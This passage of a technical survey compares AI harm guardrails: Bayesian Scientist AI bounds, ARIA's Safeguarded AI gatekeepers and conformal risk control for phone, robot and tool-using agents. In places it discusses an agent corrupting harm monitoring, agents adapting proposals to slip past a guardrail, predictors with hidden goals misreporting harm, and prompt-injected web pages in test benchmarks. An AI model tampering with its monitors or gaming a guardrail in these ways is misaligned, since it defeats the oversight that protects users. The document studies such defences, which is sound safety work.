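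The true theory will usually gain probability as data come in, so a much higher cutoff may well keep it. But the theorem also has to cover cases where the true theory loses probability. Suppose a possible first observation has a 1% chance under the true theory and is certain under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls roughly a hundredfold and never recovers.

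### When the truth is not among the theories

If none of the theories is true, part of the i.i.d. result still holds. The cautious theory's harm probability is eventually at least as high as that of the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy, but the closest theory's probability may be much too low.

If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one of them. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, which assign heads probability p and 1 − p. The posterior swings between them forever, repeatedly coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

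The same example shows how the harm bound fails. Suppose a command does harm half the time, but the probability of harm is 40% under one theory and 60% under the other. After 10,000 runs, the numbers of harmful and harmless runs typically differ by about 100, which gives one theory odds of about e^40 to 1 over the other. If there are more harmless runs, the odds favour the 40% theory and the bound is 40%, which is too low. This happens almost half the time, however many runs the company records.

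The second theorem has no version for a missing truth, since its cutoff would have to be below zero.

In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption that some theory in the class is correct. Their theories are causal models written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length. They argue from the Church–Turing thesis that this language can express every known scientific model. That makes it plausible that the class contains the true theory, but the true theory has a tiny prior in a class this large, so the cutoff must be tiny too.

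### Harm and recorded harm

The set of theories can protect against tampering with the records, which conformal calibration cannot address. Two theories might differ only in what the harm label means, with the label being 1 when harm has occurred under the first theory and when the monitoring system has recorded harm under the second. While the monitoring works, the data cannot distinguish the two theories, so their relative probability stays at its prior value.

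If the monitoring fails, the labels will match the second theory, and the first will lose probability. Until then, the set very probably contains both theories if the cutoff is low enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it. A conformal wrapper has only the recorded labels, so an agent that corrupted the monitoring would make its own calibration records look better.

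### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the two bounds in a simulated game. In each round, an agent picks one of ten options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten on-or-off features, which the agent knows. A hidden ten-bit vector determines which features add to the average reward. The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible vectors equal probability and updates these probabilities after every reward.

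If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected value of the highest average reward among ten arms. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. To keep the risk at 10%, the average has to be about 1.28 below the threshold.

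Each episode lasted up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. The guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated harm probability exceeded a limit C. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths with a low limit, many at C = 10% |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all theories | No deaths with a low limit, frequent deaths with a higher one |
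| Second theorem, α near 0 | Maximum over a large set | Few deaths and little reward, because it blocked almost everything |
| Second theorem, α near 1 | Maximum over a very small set | Frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |
| First theorem | The cautious theory's estimate | Few deaths and little reward |

With cutoffs in the middle of the range, the second theorem's guardrail did about as well as the posterior predictive one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. So in this game, taking the maximum had no clear advantage over averaging, although the true theory was always among the hypotheses. The game violated the first theorem's assumptions, because the data were not independent and some vectors describe the same rewards.

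The researchers also measured how often the second theorem's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is uninformative once α is above about 0.001. The actual frequency was well above this bound. But with a large α, the estimate was usually too low for arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, and the safer arms kept the average high. Marginal coverage has the same weakness, since it can be high overall even when the errors fall mostly on dangerous actions, where a guardrail's errors matter most.

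### LawZero's argument of 2026

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training a network to approximate the posterior is unlikely to produce one that develops goals of its own and misreports harm to achieve them.

One premise of the argument is that the training data distinguish facts from claims that people made. Another is that the exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective. A third is that the training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, the developers may not choose between two versions of the network based on what happened after they deployed them.

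A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The proof simply averages over the bands, so everything depends on whether C and R are small.

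For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The probability could be far higher if the errors had a common cause. For example, if one predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise a certain style of manipulation, it might make all 10,000 errors, and R could be as high as 0.001. They concede in an appendix that the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training loss.

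The argument about C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental. Nobody can compute C or R for a real network. Bengio and colleagues propose that red teams search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, though a search that found none would not prove it.

They answer several objections. One is that a network might contain an inner optimiser, a learned process with its own aims, even though nothing rewarded it. They reply that it would still need the same rare pattern of coordinated errors. Another is that exact posteriors are infeasible to compute and data are finite. They recommend safety margins and abstention for uncertain cases, and add that approximation errors do not by themselves create a reward for steering the world. This is a reasonable answer to the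 worry about hidden goals, but a harm bound must also hold despite errors unrelated to such goals.

### Safe relative to the posterior

The theorem measures danger using the posterior. If the posterior gives the folder deletion a harm probability of 0.0236 and the true value is 0.5, the theorem uses 0.0236. A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would allow the deletion under a 5% limit without counting as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge misspecification and say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The argument also leaves out harm from uncoordinated mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to delete a folder containing the only copy of some keys.

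Even relative to the posterior, the argument needs an extra assumption, called guardrail adequacy. The guardrail checks each answer separately, but many small increases in risk may add up to a large one. Suppose each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, just below a limit of 0.1. If the increases add up, the total is 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 90 and turns a risk of 0.01% into one of about 0.9%. The developers would have to show that this can't happen, or give the whole deployment a fixed risk budget.

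The 2026 guardrail also replaces the maximum over a set of theories with a single posterior probability of harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer. A theory with little posterior weight can raise that 30% only slightly, whereas such a theory could decide the outcome alone in the 2024 guardrail.

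Silence is a sensible baseline if it is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### Imprecise world models in Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan was to build "gatekeepers", which check an AI system's behaviour against a mathematical model of its surroundings and let it operate only within agreed limits. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted these models to represent Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one framework. He included Knightian uncertainty because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one.

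A small example has both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose deleting a folder does harm only if some service uses the folder and the backup is also unusable. The company knows from long experience that 5% of its backups are unusable, but has no idea whether a service uses this folder. A Bayesian model must assign that a probability, and if it assigns 10%, the probability of harm is 0.5%. An imprecise model can leave it open and give a harm probability between 0 and 5%. If the limit is 1%, a guardrail using the Bayesian model allows the deletion, while one using the imprecise model's upper bound blocks it.

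Dalrymple proposed using a convex set of subprobability distributions, which is a credal set whose members may have probabilities that add up to less than 1. The missing probability allows for cases in which the model gives no result. If a member assigns 10% to harm and 85% to no harm, a cautious verifier can count the missing 5% as harm and use 15%. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had arrived at almost the same structure through their work on AI safety.

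To check a plan, the verifier searches for the answers to the open questions that make harm most likely. One of Dalrymple's specifications limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so the gatekeeper, like Scientist AI, would measure harm against inaction. Dalrymple also points to a decision theory by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that gives each distribution in the set a weight. With such weights, a far-fetched possibility might count for less instead of being either kept in full or dropped.

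The table applies all three approaches to the original folder example. For Safeguarded AI, it assumes that the modellers list the same three explanations without assigning them probabilities.

| Approach | How it represents ignorance | Number it uses | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bound, 2024 | All theories with enough posterior weight | Highest harm probability | 0.2 |
| Scientist AI, 2026 | One posterior over all theories | Average harm probability, compared with abstaining | 0.0236 |
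| Safeguarded AI | Sets of distributions, with probabilities where the modellers can justify them | Worst case over the set | 0.2 |

The cautious bound and Safeguarded AI give the same number here, but they choose their sets differently. In the 2024 theorem, the prior and the data determine which theories stay in the set, and the prior has to be spread so widely that the set includes many imagined disasters. In Safeguarded AI, people and AI assistants write the model, and human teams audit it. They can keep the bound usable by excluding implausible possibilities, but they can also miss the encryption keys. Dalrymple's plan included monitoring during operation to detect when the real environment departs from the model. None of the three approaches gives the true value of 0.5 if nobody has thought of the keys.

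### The programme since its change of course

Dalrymple expected objections and organised the programme around three of them. Critics said that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to satisfy such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use the result. The programme was meant to answer each objection with a demonstration.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since dropped part of its earlier plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who has since become a technical adviser, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million intended for machine learning had moved to the programme's modelling and verification tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers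 less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned funding call for physical applications, such as power grids, will not go ahead. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.

The revised plan still combines Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it lists imprecise probabilistic models among the systems the tools should eventually handle. The programme ends in late 2027. Its imprecise world models remain a research goal, and no experiment like the exploding bandit has shown how tight their harm bounds would be.

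### Margins for error without calibration

Neither programme appears to have proposed conformal calibration. The closest idea in LawZero's work is a margin for the predictor's error. If the network's estimate is within 0.5 percentage points of the posterior on 99% of queries, then on those queries an estimate below 0.5% means the posterior is below 1%. Bengio and colleagues also suggest, as future work, a separate estimator for the error in the predicted deployment risk, so that the guardrail could be stricter where the error is large.

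The margin concerns the difference between the network and the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a real system. More computing power should reduce this difference, but not the difference between the posterior and the world. A conformal wrapper could correct for both errors together for actions exchangeable with those in the records. It could use either the cautious theory's estimate or the average as its score.

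## Conformal limits on harm by acting systems, 2024 to 2026

A guardrail that runs or blocks actions needs a limit on the harm it lets through, and a prediction set provides this only indirectly. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that instead limits the expected value of a chosen loss. Researchers have since applied this method to agents that operate phones and call software tools, and a related conformal threshold to a robot arm.

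### The threshold rule

Suppose the company has 999 past proposals, each with a risk score from the world model and a label for whether the action did harm. The guardrail will run any proposal whose score is at or below a threshold, and the company wants at most a 1% probability that the next proposal both runs and does harm.

The company counts the harmful records that a threshold would admit, adds one for the new case, and divides by 1,000. It picks the loosest threshold for which the result is at most 1%. This allows at most nine harmful records, so the threshold is just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful ones.

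To see why this works, suppose we know all 1,000 cases but not which one is new. The company's threshold admits at most nine harmful records, and the new case adds at most one, so it is no looser than the loosest threshold that admits at most ten harmful cases out of the 1,000. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new case is harmful and admitted by that loosest threshold is at most 10/1,000. The company's threshold is at least as strict, so the same bound applies to it.

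The same argument covers losses that come in degrees. If L_i(τ) is the loss from record i at threshold τ, and B is the largest possible loss, the company takes the loosest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the loss is hours of repair work, capped at 100, and the limit is an average of one hour per proposal, admitted actions in the 999 records may account for at most 900 hours of repairs. If the loss is instead 1 when a prediction set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes split conformal prediction.

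The limit is usually fairly tight. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The proof requires that loosening the threshold never lowers the loss for any case. This fails if blocking can also do harm, for instance when the guardrail stops a security update. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit was set. Their repair replaces each case's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Applying the repair only to the average loss is less conservative, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that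 the guarantee is then only asymptotic. Neither version helps much if blocking is often harmful, because even the strictest threshold has a high loss.

### Three harm rates

"At most 1% harm" can refer to several rates. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, 500 of which would do harm. The guardrail lets 1,000 of the proposals run, and 100 of those do harm.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
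| Harm per proposal | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Harm per executed action | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Share of harmful proposals let through | 100 / 500 | 20% |

The rule above limits harm per proposal. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend this kind of limit when total harm has a fixed budget, since a 1% limit allows an average of 100 harmful actions in 10,000 proposals. They note that a procedure can stay within such a budget by running a few fairly risky actions. Someone who wants every executed action to be low-risk should limit harm per executed action.

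If harmful proposals become twice as common but the world model scores them as before, harm per proposal doubles at the same threshold, while the share of harmful proposals let through stays at 20%. An agent can lower its harm per proposal by adding trivial harmless proposals, but this doesn't change the share of harmful ones let through.

### Limiting harm among the actions that run

The company can't bound harm per executed action by applying the same rule to only the records that passed, because selection disrupts exchangeability, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out. Harm per executed action can also fall as the threshold loosens, because more harmless actions run.

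One solution is an upper confidence bound on the harm rate among the admitted records. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. If a threshold admits 299 independent records and none involved harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm rate among actions it admits is below 1%. If one record involved harm, the company needs 473 admitted records to reach the same conclusion. Trying many thresholds and keeping any that passes would raise the chance of accepting one with too high a harm rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by testing from the strictest threshold towards looser ones and stopping at the first failure.

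Bai and Jin give each proposal an e-value, a non-negative number E computed from the records and the proposal's score, such that the expected value of harm × E is at most 1. Running an action only if E is at least 1/α keeps expected harm per proposal within α. For a batch of m proposals, the guardrail can run k of them if each has an e-value of at least m/(αk). With 100 proposals and a 10% limit, running 20 requires e-values of at least 50, and running five requires at least 200. Each harmful action that runs adds 1/k to the harm rate among the actions run. Because 1/k is at most α/m times that action's e-value, the expected harm rate is at most α.

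This average counts a batch in which nothing runs as zero harm. For a batch of one, the guarantee is therefore the same as a limit on harm per proposal, so it gives no added benefit to a guardrail that decides on each command as it arrives.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) handles proposals that arrive one at a time from a model that keeps learning. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be flagged as wrong by an automatic checker. For each candidate threshold, the method bets against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, and uses the threshold only after winning enough. If conditions stay stable enough, then with high probability the error rate among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. The checker labels every answer, released or not, but a company that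 blocks a deletion doesn't know what the deletion would have done.

Kotte shows that if a share μ of proposals is harmful, any method that limits harm per executed action to α must block at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all proposals. With 20% harmful proposals and a 1% limit, this is 19%, and only a perfect harm score achieves this minimum. If the score carries no information about harm, the guardrail has to block everything. Kotte tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and error limit, and with limits below 20%, the most successful method could certify only 80.

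### A hybrid guardrail

These parts combine into a guardrail that uses a Bayesian or credal world model without relying on its probabilities, as the following construction illustrates.

1. Freeze the world model and the rule that decides which theories are plausible.
2. For each of the 999 past proposals, compute the highest harm probability that any plausible theory gives, using only what was known before the action ran. This is the score.
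3. Label each proposal by whether it did harm.
4. Set the threshold so that it admits at most nine harmful records.
5. Run a new proposal only if its score is at or below the threshold.

Step 3 needs outcomes only for proposals that the new threshold would admit, because a blocked proposal adds nothing to the loss. A company whose existing guardrail uses the same score can therefore tighten its threshold using its own records. To loosen it, the company needs outcomes for actions it has been blocking.

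Now suppose that none of the theories covers encryption keys. The old guardrail ran every proposal that scored below 0.001, which was 800 of the 999, and 40 of those did harm. If the scores had been true upper bounds, the expected number of harmful actions would have been below one. The wrapper lowers the threshold until at most nine of the 40 pass. The number of harmless actions it also blocks depends on how the harmful ones' scores rank among the 800.

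| Position of the 40 harmful proposals | Proposals admitted | Harm among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 highest scores | About 648 | 1.4% |
| Spread evenly | About 194 | 4.6% |
| Among the 200 lowest scores | About 48 | 19% |

In each case, if the records and the next proposal are exchangeable, the probability that the next proposal runs and does recorded harm is at most 1%, even though the true theory is missing. Like marginal coverage, this limit is only an average, and it fails if the agent selects or adapts its proposals to get past the guardrail. The real rate varies around 1% from one set of 999 records to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Admitting at most four harmful records instead of nine would give about 97% confidence that the real rate is below 1%.

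The conformal wrapper uses only the order of the scores, so the choice between the highest harm probability and the posterior average depends on how well each ranks proposals. If the set includes a far-fetched theory that predicts disaster after every deletion, the highest probability is always 1, and the threshold has to admit every proposal or none. That theory also raises the posterior average a little for every proposal, but the average still ranks proposals by the other theories' predictions. The average may therefore be the better score for calibration, although the highest probability is safer to use without calibration.

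Calibration can also loosen a guardrail. If the theories overestimate the danger, the threshold might rise to 0.2 while harm per proposal stays below 1%. A cautious company could require that the score be at or below the calibrated threshold and that the highest harm probability across the theories in the set be at most 1%. The extra condition only blocks more actions, so the conformal limit still holds. If the true theory is in the set, every action that runs has a true harm probability of at most 1%.

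### Tests on phones, robots and software tools

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to screen the actions of an agent that operates a phone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does the same for a robot arm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm that a tool-using agent does over a whole task. None of the three uses a Bayesian or credal score.

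| System | Score | Rate limited | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Trained classifier | Harm per proposed step | 5% | 2.42% in one analysis, 5.67% in another |
| Robot shield | Classifier applied to a world model's predictions | Share of spills let through | 12% | 14% |
| G-CARB | Sum of features with hand-set weights | Tasks with any recorded harm | 5% | 3.5% and 4.1% for two language models |

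CORA's classifier for phone agents, the Guardian, scores each proposed tap, text entry or swipe using the user's goal and the current screen. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the user's goal. Without this protection, the threshold had to fall from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the limit, and harm per step was still higher than with it, at 4.19%.

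Feng and colleagues say a 1% setting ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their loss counts harm per proposed step rather than per executed step. In the first analysis, about 2.7% of the executed steps did harm, and the difference between the two rates was small because 90% of the 1,075 held-out steps ran. The difference would be much larger for a guardrail that blocks most proposals.

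The 5.67% comes from an analysis of the Diagnostician at the same threshold and limit. Compared with the first analysis, 36 more steps ran and 35 more did harm. This is what would have happened if the Diagnostician had released steps that the Guardian had blocked. The conformal limit covers such releases only if the calibration counts them.

Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones for a separate benchmark, Phone-Harm. These tasks did not come from the same source as the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to them. On the harmful tasks, CORA executed 80% of steps, compared with 44% for the AutoGLM agent on its own. CORA had slightly more harm per step (4.4% against 3.6%) but less harm per executed step (5.3% against 6.4%).

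Kim and colleagues' robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill counted as harm. Before each movement, a world model predicted what the robot's sensors would register, and a classifier used that prediction to estimate the probability of a spill. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which helped to tell whether the bottle was full. Without calibration, the classifier using the camera model's predictions estimated a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills.

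The researchers let the robot spill 50 times and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest spill probability among those cases, which was 0.02 for the camera model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They then tested each model in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Calibration made the two models about equally safe. With either model, the robot spilled in 14% of the full-bottle trials, which is consistent with the 12% target given the small sample. But the model with touch, which was the better world model, allowed 60% of the harmless pours with an empty bottle, while the camera model allowed only 18%.

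In their other task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A camera shows temperature poorly, and the safety controller trained with the camera-only world model left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. The controller had not learnt that lifting the pan was the safe response, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem. When the researchers trained the world model to predict infrared images from the camera's view, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

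A limit on harm at each step can still allow a lot of harm over a whole task, because the risks of the steps add up. Some harm also arises only from a combination of steps, such as reading a private certificate, copying part of it into a note and emailing the note to an outsider.

Yu and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case. The loss is 1 if any recorded harm occurs before the guardrail stops the agent, and it stays 1 even if the agent later repairs the damage. Loosening the threshold lets the agent continue longer, so it never lowers the loss, as conformal risk control requires. The steps within a task may depend on each other in any way, because only whole tasks have to be exchangeable.

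They replayed recorded tasks from a benchmark in which some web pages and messages contain malicious instructions, using 984 tasks for each of two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They split the tasks into calibration and test halves 200 times. For comparison, they also calibrated a guardrail on the rate of harm per executed step.

| Model and limit | Harm per step, step-based guardrail | Harmful tasks, step-based guardrail | Harmful tasks, no guardrail |
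|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step-based guardrail met its own target in all four rows but prevented no harmful tasks in three of them. G-CARB kept the average share of harmful tasks below the limit, but with a 5% limit it interrupted about half of the Qwen2.5 tasks and 99% of the Qwen3 tasks.

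G-CARB is named after the graph it uses to select the earlier steps relevant to a proposal. On the recorded tasks, randomly selecting the same number of steps worked about as well. The graph helped in artificial tasks where the guardrail had to distinguish a leak from a harmless email sent after an unrelated private file had been read.

Yu and colleagues also prove how often a guardrail must block harmless cases when it can't make such distinctions. If a share p of cases is harmful and harmless cases produce the same scores, a limit of α requires blocking the harmless ones with probability at least 1 − α/p. With 4% harmful cases and a 1% limit, this minimum is 75%. The even spread in the hybrid example gave nearly the same result, with about 194 of 800 proposals admitted and the other 76% blocked.

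### A limit of one in a million

Because the rule adds one worst-case loss to the records, it has the same minimum sample size as split conformal prediction. A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled proposals, even if none did harm. With exactly that many, the threshold must not admit any harmful one among them. At 1,000 proposals a day, collecting them takes almost three years, during which the agent and the servers must not change in ways that matter. If each case is a whole task, the company needs 999,999 labelled tasks instead.

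A better proof alone would not fix this. If one proposal in 1,000 does harm, there is still a 37% chance that 999 independent records show none, so without further assumptions, clean records of that size cannot support a much lower limit. Limiting the share of harmful proposals let through requires fewer records but more accidents, at least 99 for a 1% limit. Kim and colleagues could tolerate 50 accidents because each was only a rice spill.

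A company could calibrate on a more common event that precedes serious harm, such as deleting a file that some service still uses. Suppose 9,999 records support a limit of one in 10,000 for this proxy, and at most 1% of such deletions lead to a serious outage. The limit for serious outages that begin this way is then one in a million. To be 95% confident of the 1% figure, the company needs to observe 299 such deletions without a serious outage. If these deletions run at most once in 10,000 proposals, collecting 299 takes about three million proposals. The company could instead stage the deletions on copies of its servers, if the copies respond like the live ones. It also needs to assume that serious harm always involves the proxy event, but deleting an encryption key that no service has opened for months might cause serious harm without deleting a file in use.

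The company could include near misses in the calibration as small losses, for example 0.01 compared with 1 for a disaster. This would give it more information about which scores are dangerous. It would not lower the minimum number of records, because the new case's outcome is unknown and still has to be counted as a possible disaster with loss 1. Near misses may be more useful for training the world model, where they can improve how it ranks proposals.

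The remaining option is to use a model to extrapolate from moderate harm to severe harm. Suppose 1% of repairs take longer than eight hours and 0.1% take longer than 16. If the probability falls tenfold with every additional eight hours, the probability that a repair takes longer than 40 hours is one in a million. If it instead falls tenfold every time the duration doubles, that probability is about one in 21,000. Both curves fit the two observed rates exactly. A Bayesian or credal model can include both, and its upper probability would be the higher one, but the bound again depends on which curves the model includes.

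### Errors in the harm labels

The conformal guarantee covers only recorded harm. If some harm goes unrecorded, the real limit is the chosen limit plus the probability that an action runs and does unrecorded harm. Unrecorded harm in one proposal out of 10,000 can raise a 1% limit only to 1.01%, but it can raise a limit of one in a million to 101 in a million.

Labeling harmless actions as harmful is a safer error, but it can make the guardrail useless. If staff mislabel 1% of harmless actions this way, 900 harmless records will contain about nine false alarms, which use up the whole allowance in the 999-record example.

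The published systems have labels of uncertain quality. Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge harm in tests, and report that it agreed well with human annotators. However, its instructions for two of the three types of harm are to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient. A company that labelled its calibration records this way would tend to miss harm and set the threshold too loosely. The labels also use only what is visible at the current step. This keeps future information out of training, but the labels can miss damage that appears later.

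Yu and colleagues' records detect a leaked private marker only if the agent copies it exactly, so a paraphrased secret could go undetected. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently checked the labels. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee is relative to the automatic checker and that harm outside its scope requires other safeguards.

The company can estimate how much harm its labels miss by having experts re-examine a random sample of executed actions marked harmless. If the experts find no harm in 300 of these, the company can be 95% confident that less than 1% of such actions did unnoticed harm. To show with the same confidence that the share is below one in a million, the experts would have to examine about three million actions and find no harm.
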